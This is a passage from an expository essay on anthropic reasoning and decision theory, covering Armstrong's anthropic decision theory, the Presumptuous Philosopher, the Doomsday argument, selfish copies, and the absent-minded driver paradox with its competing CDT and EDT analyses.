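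Armstrong calls the first kind of behavior SIA-like and the second SSA-like, because the prices match those of a thirder and a halfer who follow CDT. The match with SSA includes its least attractive feature, the reference class. Suppose that Beauty's average also covers *Ω* other people, whom the coupon doesn't affect. There are then 2 + *Ω* people after tails and 1 + *Ω* after heads, and always buying is worth

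$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{2(1-x)}{2+\Omega}-\tfrac12\cdot\frac{x}{1+\Omega}$$

This is zero when *x* = 2(1 + *Ω*)/(4 + 3*Ω*).

| Bystanders in the average | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50p |
| 1 | 57.1p |
| 10 | 64.7p |
| 100 | 66.4p |
| Very many | Just under 66.7p |

Armstrong calls this closely analogous to the effect of widening SSA's reference class. If the class consists of Beauty's awakenings and *Ω* bystanders, a randomly chosen member is one of her awakenings with probability 2/(2 + *Ω*) after tails and 1/(1 + *Ω*) after heads. Her credence in tails under SSA is then 2(1 + *Ω*)/(4 + 3*Ω*), which exactly equals the price.

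It is easier to say whose welfare one cares about than which group one is a random member of, so this is some progress. But the result is still odd, because an averaging Beauty would pay more for a coupon after learning of a hundred people on a distant planet whom it can't help or harm. Average utilitarians already have to defend verdicts like this in cases without copies or amnesia.

### Sleeping Beauty and Snow White

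Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. A selfish person cares about her own future, or she could hardly make plans, but with copies or amnesia it is unclear what counts as her own future. Armstrong considers two answers. A person might continue as long as her body does, or as long as her psychology does.

To separate them, he gives two otherwise identical people different names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, with equal chances for each. The table shows how each outcome looks to Sleeping Beauty if everyone buys at *x* pounds. Snow White's view is the same with the names swapped.

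| World | Probability | Adds everyone's winnings | Averages | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
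| Highest acceptable price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about what happens to Sleeping Beauty, so she gains and loses nothing in a world where only Snow White exists. Her expected value is exactly half that of someone who adds up everyone's gains, but the highest price she should pay is the same. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty ignores Snow White after tails but cares about whoever exists after heads, since that person has her psychology. Her expected value is therefore the same as that of someone who averages everyone's gains.

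The factor of a half matters to people with mixed motives. Someone who values the averager's total and the adder's total equally will pay up to 60p. Replacing the adder's total with the physically selfish one lowers the limit to about 57p.

Psychological selfishness is strange because Snow White is just as similar to Sleeping Beauty after tails as after heads, yet her losses count in only one case. Armstrong suggests seeing it as an equal mix of adding and spite. A spiteful Beauty subtracts her copy's winnings from her own, so always buying is worth nothing to her after tails and −*x* after heads, or −*x*/2 on average. Averaging this with the adder's 1 − 3*x*/2 gives 1/2 − *x*.

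An earlier version of Armstrong's theory gave every selfish agent a limit of 1/2, but *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues for 2/3. Imagine that a gnome sits in each of two cells before the toss. After heads, the machine puts a person in one cell chosen at random, and after tails it puts a person in each. A gnome who sees a person arrive becomes 2/3 confident of tails by ordinary updating, since an arrival in that cell is twice as likely after tails as after heads. If the gnome cares only about that person's money, it should advise paying up to 2/3. Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore this advice.

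If the people care about one another, the gnome can't simply use its new credence. Adding up linked winnings after updating would give a price of 4/5, which repeats the mistake behind "yea" in the game with ten deciders. The gnomes should settle their advice before the toss, because a gnome in an empty cell still has a stake in what an altruist next door does. If the people are selfish, a gnome in an empty cell has nobody to care about, and the price is 2/3 whether it is calculated before the toss or after updating.

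In the discussion below the essay, Beluga also argued for 1/2 from an egoist's point of view. Someone else might have been in this cell if the coin had landed the other way, but Beluga asked why an egoist should count that person as herself just because they would have had the same cell. A commenter replied by supposing that the egoist is told she is in cell B. If she now counts the winnings of whoever is in cell B, buying is worth −*x* with probability 1/4 and 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so the most she will pay rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the cell has nothing to do with the payment.

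She can keep her limit at 1/2 by counting only half of the cell B winnings after tails, reasoning that she might equally have been the person in the other cell. But "might equally have been" looks like a self-locating probability, which ADT was supposed to make unnecessary.

Physical selfishness has a similar problem. The table's two probabilities of 1/4 are ordinary world probabilities only if chance decides who exists after heads. Suppose the machine always creates Sleeping Beauty after heads, just as the researchers always wake Beauty on Monday. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty then exists after either result and should pay up to £1/2. Snow White exists only after tails, so she should pay up to £1. Neither knows which she is, and they have to act alike. If we give their interests equal weight, the limit is £2/3 again, but a selfish woman has no obvious reason to weight them equally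 unless she thinks she is equally likely to be either of them.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom used the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher as an argument against SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and the evidence so far favors neither. In Armstrong's version, the universe contains a trillion observers on one theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the other. Before the physicists can run the experiment that would decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says that SIA makes the larger universe almost certain, and he will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. He keeps betting even when strong experimental evidence goes against him.

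SIA favors the larger universe only if it contains more people in the philosopher's exact position. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would give him no reason to prefer the larger one. He would be a trillion trillion times more likely to exist there as somebody, but less likely by the same factor to be this particular philosopher. Suppose, then, that the larger universe contains *N* such philosophers, where *N* is a trillion trillion, and the smaller one contains only one.

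Under ADT, what he should bet depends on his preferences. Let a coupon cost *x* pounds and pay £1 if the universe is the larger one. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings values buying at

$$\tfrac12N(1-x)-\tfrac12x$$

which is positive for any price below *N*/(*N* + 1). He will risk almost the whole pound for a tiny profit, just like Bostrom's philosopher. Armstrong sees nothing absurd in this, because any gain in the larger universe happens a trillion trillion times over. He considers it no stranger than other cases where very large utilities outweigh very small probabilities.

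That defense explains the bets without making them look much more sensible. If experiments made the smaller universe a million times more likely than the larger, the altruist would still bet heavily on the larger one, since *N* is far more than a million. The difference is that he can agree with the physicists about the odds. He also bets differently if the gains don't multiply. If all the philosophers in a universe jointly make a single bet for a single charity, he accepts only even odds, whereas a philosopher who updates by SIA and credits himself with the whole result still accepts a trillion trillion to one.

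Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because he gets only one prize in the larger universe however many others win too. By Armstrong's own table, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. To extend the physically selfish column to this case, let each of the *N* possible philosophers have an equal chance of being the one in the smaller universe. Any given philosopher then has only a 1/(2*N*) chance of existing there and losing his stake, so he values the coupon at

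$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\frac{1}{2N}\,x$$

The selfish philosopher should buy at any price below *N*/(*N* + 1), the same limit as the altruist's. Armstrong is right that a selfish philosopher doesn't value the other philosophers' prizes. His odds are still extreme because, in the smaller universe, the loser would almost certainly have been somebody else.

So a man who cares only about his own money can end up making the presumptuous bets. Beluga noticed that paying 2/3 for the coupon has this consequence and didn't consider it a strong objection, but it does limit Armstrong's claim to have removed the paradox. Armstrong suggests that people find the philosopher more absurd than a thirder Beauty because they imagine the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as caring about all her awakenings. That may well be true, but even odds are the right answer only if the selfishness they imagine is psychological.

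### Two coupons for doomsday

SSA also leads to the equally notorious Doomsday argument, associated with Brandon Carter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out after 200 billion people have lived and a 50% chance that it survives until there have been 200 trillion. If you reason as a random member of all humans who will ever live, you were a thousand times more likely to be this particular person in the smaller population, so your credence in survival should fall from 1/2 to 1/1001. The argument fails under SIA because the larger population gains weight by the same factor of a thousand.

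Armstrong argues that people with different preferences need not disagree about how likely humanity is to die out, because ADT deals only in decisions. He therefore recasts the argument as a decision. An event *X* has probability *p* and would ensure humanity's survival, giving a total population of *Ω*, which now stands for everyone who ever lives. Without *X*, the total is a smaller number *ω*. A second event *Y* also has probability *p* but does not affect survival. You can have a coupon that pays £1 if *X* happens or one that pays £1 if *Y* happens.

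If you want to raise the average welfare of all humans, you divide each pound by the number of people who ever live:

$$\text{coupon on }X:\ \frac{p}{\Omega}\qquad\qquad \text{coupon on }Y:\ p\left(\frac{p}{\Omega}+\frac{1-p}{\omega}\right)$$

The coupon on *Y* is always worth more than the coupon on *X*, and with *p* = 1/2 and the populations above, it is worth about 500 times as much. A believer in the Doomsday argument would value it at the same multiple, because her credence is 1/2 in *Y* and 1/1001 in *X*.

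The averager, however, need not think extinction is more likely than the known odds. She prefers *Y* because it may pay out in a small population, where a pound raises the average more. Someone who cares about total welfare is indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong associates psychological selfishness with SSA-like behavior here too, but a selfish buyer who knows when she lives should also be indifferent. She exists whether or not humanity survives, and future people are not copies of her, so each coupon gives her the same chance of £1.

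Armstrong concludes that the averager's choice only looks like a fear of doom, and that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. The two coupons support the first claim but give less support to the second, because people who accept the Doomsday argument take it to be about what to believe. They can agree that an averager would choose the same coupon for another reason and still expect humanity to die out soon.

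### Has the puzzle become an ethical one?

Wei Dai has remarked that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. In his version of the philosopher's story, the physicists' experiment costs a dollar. If people skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is the larger one, a power plant built on that theory will explode and kill someone. If the larger universe has a trillion times as many people facing this choice, skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars there for every death in the smaller universe. The question becomes whether a trillion one-dollar savings can outweigh a life, rather than how confident the philosopher should be.

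Dai saw several ways to respond. People who are surer of their views about evidence than of their ethics could adjust their ethics to fit, and people who are surer of their ethics could adjust their views about evidence instead. One could also conclude that beliefs shouldn't depend so closely on morality and that the approach is mistaken. He said he had gone back and forth between the first two.

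In Armstrong's defense, anyone whose choices affect populations of different sizes already has to decide whether to add or average, and they can't settle that with a theory of credence. The decision is often easy for Beauty. If she leaves the experiment on Wednesday with all her winnings, she has every reason to add them and hardly any to average them. An agent who serves a cause, such as making paperclips, has no ethical puzzle to solve, because the number of paperclips is the same from everyone's point of view.

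Selfish people are in a harder position. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent could value its own experiences, whatever they turn out to be. It could start with a detailed description of one person and value that person's welfare. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Dai thinks only the second design is stable, and humans can't have it because nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain.

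In the comments he shows with an example why the first design is unstable. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you would want her to give the other copy the two units, since both copies are your future. But if she is selfish in the same way as you, she will take the one unit for herself, so you would want to change your own values before you are copied.

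Another commenter thought that a selfish person doesn't need a description of herself because she can refer to herself directly. The word "me" refers to whoever is thinking it, just as a memory address refers to data on whichever computer stores the address. This works until someone copies the computer. Each copy then has an address that refers to its own data, and before the copying there was no fact about which copy's data the address would refer to.

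Armstrong accepts much of this. He thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could redefine it for themselves would have a motive to do so. He would also start with what you want and infer a useful concept of identity from that, whereas the usual approach first settles which future person is you and then works out what a selfish person in your position wants. Agents with different preferences could then have different concepts of identity without any of them being mistaken. He therefore treats the two selfish columns in his table as definitions, not as claims about what a person really is.

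Beauty's choice of column determines the price, but she may have no preference that favours one column over another. A woman who only wants to avoid pain herself knows what she wants in every ordinary situation, but that doesn't determine whether she should count Snow White's losses after heads. Whether the philosopher should pay 50p or almost £1 depends on the same choice. Yudkowsky's lottery raises a further problem for inferring identity from preferences, if he is right that deciding whom to care about would not change which numbers he should expect to see.

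## The absent-minded driver, where the probability depends on the choice

In the problems so far, something outside the agent's control has usually determined how many times she wakes or how many copies of her exist. Piccione and Rubinstein also described what they called the paradox of the absentminded driver, in which the agent's own choices affect how many times he has to choose. Most replies to their 1997 paper were about this case. The driver is one person who cares only about where he spends the night, so he doesn't have to decide how much other copies matter to him.

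The driver is sitting in a bar, planning his journey home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which he values at 0. The second leads home, which he values at 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel, which he values at 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He can't leave himself a note.

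### The plan made in the bar

If the driver can only choose between always leaving and always continuing, he should plan to continue, which is worth 1. He can't get home, because he would have to do different things at two exits he can't tell apart.

He does better if he tosses a coin at each exit. Suppose he continues with probability *p* whenever he reaches one. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

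$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

With a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.25. The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. He should therefore use a coin weighted so that he continues two times out of three.

In most decisions, tossing a coin can't beat the best fixed choice. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat Isbell's 1957 proof that randomizing at the moment of choice can be strictly better only if the agent might face the same decision twice without knowing it. The driver gets home only if he chooses differently at the two exits, which tossing a coin at each exit makes possible.

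### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose first that he has no coin and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the one he is at. Leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he now wants to leave. But if he reasons like this, he would have left at the first exit he came to, so this must be the first exit and he should continue. If he would always continue, however, he may well be at the second exit, and he again wants to leave.

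People usually abandon a plan because their tastes have changed or they have learned something. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither has happened to the driver. He still wants what he wanted in the bar, and he was already certain then that he would reach an exit.

The conflict remains if he has a coin. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. Over 900 trips, he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. A thirder's credence that he is at the second is therefore 600/1500 = 2/5. For any plan *p*, it is

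$$P(\text{second exit})=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

In his online explanation, *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky gives the probability of being at the second exit as 3/5 for the same plan, but his own odds of 3 to 2 favor the first exit. A halfer divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches, which gives *p*/2, or 1/3 for this plan. Under either method, the probability is undefined until the driver chooses *p*.

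Now let a thirder who planned on 2/3 reconsider at an exit. He holds his credence of 2/5 fixed, since nothing he does now can change where he is, and chooses a new *p* for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. The expected value is

$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p)=\tfrac15(8+6p-9p^2)$$

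This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3, so he switches to 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 from the start averages only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip, the same as if he drove to the motel every time.

If he reasons this way at every exit, his credence of 2/5 was also wrong, because he would already have switched to 1/3 at the first exit. With *p* = 1/3, his credence that he is at the second exit is 1/4, and the same calculation now gives 1/2. A driver who believes he has been continuing with probability *p* wants to switch to 2/3 − *p*/2. Repeating this takes him from 2/3 to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, approaching 4/9, where he no longer wants to change. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent plan. It is worth about 1.19 per trip, less than he would get by keeping to 2/3.

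### Deciding only for the exit at hand

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this produces a paradox. They say that when he is at an exit, he can decide only what to do there. If there is another exit ahead, he will make that decision when he arrives, having forgotten this one. He should therefore take his behavior at the other exit as given. He also knows that any reasoning that convinces him at one exit would convince him at the other.

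Let *q* be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other exit. A thirder's credence that he is at the first exit is then 1/(1 + *q*). If he continues with probability *p* at this exit only, his expected value is

$$\frac{1}{1+q}\big(4p(1-q)+pq\big)+\frac{q}{1+q}\big(4(1-p)+p\big)=\frac{4q+(4-6q)\,p}{1+q}$$

If *q* is less than 2/3, a larger *p* is better, so he should continue for certain. If *q* is more than 2/3, he should leave for certain. In both cases, he would act differently than he expected. Only *q* = 2/3 avoids this, because his expected payoff then doesn't depend on *p*. Leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He therefore has no reason to deviate from the plan he made at the bar, so the plan is stable.

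Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this reasoning in their original paper, where they also proved that the best plan is always stable in this sense. The reasoning seems natural for an organization whose members share a goal and follow identical instructions but can't talk to one another, which is one way to read the driver's problem. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that it is the only reasonable way for one person to think. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he knows he will face identical circumstances at the next exit.

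They also describe a driver who does control what happens at the next exit. At every exit, he runs a computer program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. Before following its advice, he may erase it and install another that continues with a fixed probability for the rest of the trip. Suppose the original program recommends 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. If he assumes that he kept the original at any earlier exit, erasing it has an expected payoff of 1.8, and keeping it has one of 1.6. He can't avoid this result by treating his action at the next exit as fixed, since his choice now determines what he does there. Yet a driver who always erased the program would average 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 for one who never did.

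Schwarz (2008) raises other objections to the repair in an unpublished draft, *The Absentminded Driver*. At *q* = 2/3, every option is equally good, so the driver has no positive reason to toss the recommended coin. It is then hard to see why he should be certain that he would toss it at the other exit. Without that certainty, he should simply leave or continue.

The repair also depends on having a coin with the right bias. If the driver has only a fair coin, then in the bar, planning to toss it at each exit is worth 1.25, more than always continuing or always leaving. At an exit, if he expects to toss it at the other exit too, tossing it here is worth about 1.67 and continuing for certain is worth 2. If he expects to continue for certain at the other exit, he would rather leave. None of his three options is stable, even though tossing is clearly the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reject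 Aumann and his colleagues' view that cases without a coin are uninteresting, because they hold that rationality concerns choosing from whatever options an agent has.

Even with the right coin, the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an exit. Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would therefore accept 4/3 as a fair price for the trip in the bar but refuse it at the first exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, reply that absent-minded people's probabilities may change without new information. They imagine a passenger in a car that leaves with probability 1/2 at each exit it reaches. Before the trip, the chance that the car will leave at the first exit is 1/2. When a thirder passenger sees an exit, his credence that the car leaves at the first one drops to 1/3, because he sees two exits on trips that go past the first. The passenger decides nothing,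 so the change can't come from a mistake about what he controls.

A driver can lose money even if his policy is stable, meaning that he has no reason to depart from it at one exit if he expects to follow it at the other. Suppose that at every exit someone offers him 1.5 to abandon the trip, and that if he refuses, he continues with probability 2/3. Always accepting is worth 1.5 and always refusing is worth 4/3. But if he expects to refuse at the other exit, he values refusing at 1.6, so he refuses. If he expects to accept at every exit, he knows that he is at the first, where refusing is worth only 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, so he accepts. Both policies are stable, so stability alone doesn't lead him to choose always accepting.

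### Four ways to drive home

In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) connects these disagreements to those about Sleeping Beauty. He shows that the four pairings of halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT lead to different solutions. His 2008 draft contains formulas for all four.

A thirder who follows CDT reasons like the driver Aumann and his colleagues describe. His present choice doesn't affect what he does at the other exit, so he holds *q* fixed, and only 2/3 is stable.

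A thirder who follows EDT treats his choice here as evidence of what he does at both exits. It is therefore also evidence about where he is, since a driver who rarely continues is rarely at the second exit. He sets *q* equal to *p* throughout the formula and gets

$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}=\frac{2(4p-3p^2)}{1+p}$$

A thirder's expected payoff, 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The factor of 2/(1 + *p*) moves the peak away from that of the plan's value, 4*p* − 3*p*². Every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two exits, so a thirder counts its payoff twice, then divides by 1 + *p*, the average number of exits he reaches per trip. This gives the average payoff per exit, but the driver should want the highest average payoff per trip.

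| Probability of continuing | Average per trip | Average per exit | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | The thirder who plans on 2/3 and revises once |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 1.64 | The thirder who revises until his plan and credence agree |
| About 0.53 | 1.28 | 1.67 | The thirder who follows EDT |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.60 | The planner in the bar |

The thirder who revises his plan combines parts of both decision theories. He thinks his choice settles what he will do at a later exit but is no evidence of what he did at an earlier one. Schwarz considers this an error. He says Piccione and Rubinstein reason like followers of EDT but forget that the credence should change with the choice.

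A halfer who follows EDT keeps to his plan. He was certain to reach an exit, so reaching one doesn't change his credences about how the whole trip will go. He therefore still values each *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*² and continues with probability 2/3. On the road he values the trip at 4/3, so he would accept the offer of 1.5.

A halfer who follows CDT is in the worst position. Suppose his coin is fair. If he learns that he is at the first exit, he becomes 2/3 confident that the coin he is about to toss will come up "leave", just as Lewis's Beauty becomes 2/3 confident of heads when she learns that it is Monday. With these credences, he should continue for certain if he expects his probability of continuing to be below about 0.74, and leave for certain if he expects it to be higher. Either choice contradicts the expectation that led to it, so he has no stable option even if he can use any coin he likes.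 Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, compares such problems to the case of a man deciding whether to flee to Aleppo when Death, an expert at predicting where people go, will be waiting wherever he ends up.

In his 2008 draft, Schwarz concluded that anyone who applies ordinary decision theory to absent-minded people should be a halfer. A thirder can reply that EDT is at fault, since a thirder who follows CDT also arrives at 2/3. The two pairings that lead to 2/3 are the ones Briggs found safe from Dutch books in Beauty's case, but in the driver's case they give different values for the same trip, 8/5 and 4/3.

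### Does he learn anything at the exit?

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the assumption that 2/3 must be the right answer on the road. They argue that the driver learns something when he sees an exit, so he may have good reason to change his plan.

They divide the evening into two periods. The driver reaches the first exit in the first period. In the second, he is either at the second exit or already on the road to the dangerous area. There are three possible trips and two periods, so he could be in six situations. Milano and Perea give the two periods of each trip equal probability. When he sees an exit, he can rule out one of the six, the second period of a trip on which he has already taken the first exit. The remaining five have a total probability of ½(1 + *p*), and dividing by that gives the thirder's credences. The expected value of continuing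 with probability *p* is then

$$\frac{4p(1-p)+p^2}{\tfrac12(1+p)}$$

which is the EDT thirder's formula again, so the best *p* is about 0.53.

This depends on assuming that the driver has a chance of being in the second period with no exit in sight. If there is no second period after he takes the first exit, seeing an exit rules nothing out, and Milano and Perea acknowledge that his best choice would again be 2/3. The assumption resembles the argument that Beauty learns something because she might have slept through Tuesday, so people who reject that argument can object here too.

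Milano and Perea say that their answer doesn't depend on EDT. But to get 0.53, they vary the probability of continuing at both exits together and let the driver's credence about which exit he is at vary with it. A driver with the same credences who treats the other exit as fixed gets 2/3.

They also defend their answer with a Dutch book. A bookie offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every exit, all on whether he ends up safe, either at home or at the motel. They prove that the driver is protected from a sure loss only if his odds on safety are twice as high at an exit as they were in the bar, and conclude that committing to the original plan would expose him to such a loss. The proof supports the thirder's credences, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3. A driver who always continues with probability 2/3 has odds of 2 to 1 on safety in the bar. At an exit, a thirder's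 credence in safety is 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1, which is twice the odds in the bar, as the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the driver considers only the bet in front of him, because he doesn't control what he bets at the other exit. If he reasoned about driving in the same way, he would again arrive at 2/3, the answer Aumann and his colleagues gave.

Milano and Perea accept that a driver who has to fix his behavior in the bar should choose 2/3, but they consider him in effect a passenger. They think a driver who is free to decide on the road should choose 0.53, which lowers his expected payoff by about 0.06 per trip. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz (2003) also thinks that the driver may value his strategies differently on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change. But he argues that this gives the driver no real reason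 to abandon his plan.

Yudkowsky finds it strange that a reasonable choice on the road could differ from the best plan or require a more complicated calculation. A driver who follows UDT repeats the calculation from the bar and continues with probability 2/3, whether or not he has learned anything. Piccione and Rubinstein also wrote in their original paper that committing to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they had no firm view about what went wrong in the reasoning at the exit.

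### A credence that waits for a plan

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one source of the trouble may be that the driver's uncertainty doesn't fit Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, an agent is uncertain about the state of the world, which must not depend on what she does. "I am at the second exit" is not such a state, because the driver can be there only if he continued at the first.

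Milano and Perea restore this independence by changing the story. In their version, being absent-minded at an exit means driving past it without noticing. The driver doesn't know whether he will miss the first exit, the second, both or neither, and his plan doesn't affect which of these happens. If he sees an exit, he learns only that he won't miss both. Missing both would take him to the motel whatever he planned, so ruling it out doesn't change which plan is best. This removes the paradox, but the story no longer has a driver who sees an exit and wonders whether he has already passed one.

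Probabilities often depend on choices without causing a paradox. A commuter's chance of being late may be 10% if she takes the train and 30% if she takes the bus. She has no single chance of being late until she decides, but she can choose by comparing the two. The driver's probability is harder to think of this way because it concerns where he already is. He can't establish it without assuming something about how he decides, even though it seems like something he should know before deciding.

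In the bar, the driver can calculate from the three payoffs alone that the best probability of continuing is 2/3. Only then can he calculate how often an exit he reaches will be the second one. His decision is therefore well defined before his credence is. This is a counterexample to the view that a rational agent must always work out how likely she is to be in each possible position before choosing.

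The driver's probability of being at the second exit depends on his plan, but it still exists. Once he has settled on continuing with probability 2/3, a thirder's credence that he is at the second exit is 2/5, and anyone who recorded many of his trips would find that about two in five of his arrivals were there. Someone who thinks that no process selects the present exit from the ones he passes would deny that 2/5 is the probability of being at the second, but they would make the same objection about Beauty's Tuesday. A halfer would say 1/3. Fixing the plan supplies the number that both formulas need, but it doesn't tell us which formula to use.

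The driver might have a credence even before he has made up his mind. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to settle on continuing with probability 1/3 or continuing for certain. Over many such trips, he would reach the second exit 2/3 of the time, so a thirder's credence would again be 2/5. But this requires him to assign probabilities to a choice he is still making, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do that.

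## Deriving probabilities from the best policy

The driver's case suggests a way to recover the credences that the policy calculation leaves out. We could start from the best policy and look for credences that would lead an agent to make the same choice when she reasons from her present position. If only one set of credences did this, we would have some reason to think it was the right set.

### Credence in proportion to expected copies

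The leading candidate is a rule known as Generalised Thirding. Call any situation in which the agent or one of her copies has to choose a decision point. For a given policy *π*, let *N*(*s*) be the expected number of times that somebody reaches decision point *s*. The agent's credence that she is now at *s* should then be

$$P(s\mid\pi)=\frac{N(s)}{\sum_{s'}N(s')}$$

For Beauty, this gives the thirder's credences. It is the long-run frequency rule that Piccione and Rubinstein called "consistency" in their 1997 paper.

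A follower of CDT can test a policy by assuming that she follows it at every other decision point, working out her credences from it, and asking whether a different action at the current point would be better. If no other action would be better, the policy passes. The driver's plan of continuing with probability 2/3 passes because of a general theorem that, if all the agents are exact copies who want the same outcome, every ex ante optimal policy passes the CDT test with Generalised Thirding credences.

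Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for a single forgetful person. Jessica Taylor proved a version in 2016 that connects UDT to CDT with SIA, and in 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described exactly which policies pass. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate these results and try to extend them to predictors and other agents who are not exact copies.

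### Why the best policy passes

Suppose the agent follows *π*, and we change her policy slightly. At every decision point she now takes action *a* with a tiny probability *ε*, and otherwise does what *π* prescribes. Let *G*(*s*, *a*) be the gain from taking *a* once, at *s*, while following *π* everywhere else. She makes the switch at *s* with a probability of about *εN*(*s*). The probability that she switches twice is proportional to *ε*², which is small enough to ignore. The value of her policy therefore changes by about

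$$\varepsilon\sum_s N(s)\,G(s,a)=\varepsilon N\sum_s P(s\mid\pi)\,G(s,a),\qquad N=\sum_s N(s)$$

The sum on the right equals what a thirder who follows CDT expects to gain by taking *a* now. If it were positive, a slightly different policy would be better than *π*, so *π* would not be optimal.

In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone offers Beauty the same bet at every awakening. She wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A thirder who follows CDT values the bet at 1/3 × 1.10 − 2/3 × 1 = −$0.30 and refuses. On Sunday, the policy of always accepting is worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45, which is −$0.30 multiplied by 3/2, the average number of awakenings. The ratio is exact here because the winnings from each awakening add up. A halfer who follows CDT values the bet at +$0.05 and accepts. Piccione and Rubinstein saw that this exposes her to a kind of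 money pump, seven years before Hitchcock's Dutch book.

The theorem doesn't require the winnings to add up, however. Take the Beauty who wants her two selves' average winnings to be as high as possible, and who should pay no more than 1/2 for Armstrong's coupon. If she buys at only one of the two tails awakenings, the average rises by only half of 1 − *x*. A thirder who follows CDT and has this goal therefore values buying now at

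$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac13(1-2x)$$

which is positive below 1/2. Armstrong calls this price SSA-like, but a thirder can arrive at it too, because what she wants already accounts for the lower price. The theorem does need all the copies to rank the outcomes in the same way, so it doesn't apply to selfish copies.

### Policies that pass without being best

The theorem works in only one direction. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days, with the usual amnesia, and she chooses A or B each time. She receives 3 if she chooses A twice, 1 if she chooses B twice and nothing if her choices differ. If she chooses A with probability *a* each time, her expected payoff is

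$$3a^2+(1-a)^2$$

The best policy is always to choose A, but three policies pass the test:

| Probability of choosing A | Expected payoff | Value of A now | Value of B now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If she expects to choose B at the other awakening, choosing A now would lower her payoff by 1, so "always B" passes. The middle policy also passes, even though it has the lowest expected payoff.

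Better credences can't solve this problem. Beauty wakes twice whatever happens, so halfers and thirders agree that today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. Even if she knew it was Monday, she would choose B if she expected to choose B on Tuesday. She needs a way to change both choices together, and comparing whole policies gives her one.

A follower of EDT would treat her choice as evidence about the other awakening, compare 3 with 1 and choose A. But this doesn't help in a case that Piccione and Rubinstein describe, in which a man makes two different kinds of choice and has forgotten the first by the time he makes the second. He does best with R followed by *r*. But if he plans on L followed by *l*, changing either choice alone doesn't improve the result, so the inferior plan also passes the test. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld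 and colleagues, 2023) examines a form of EDT in which an agent treats one choice as evidence about another only when she can't tell the two situations apart. When she never faces such situations, the same policies pass the CDT test and the corresponding EDT test.

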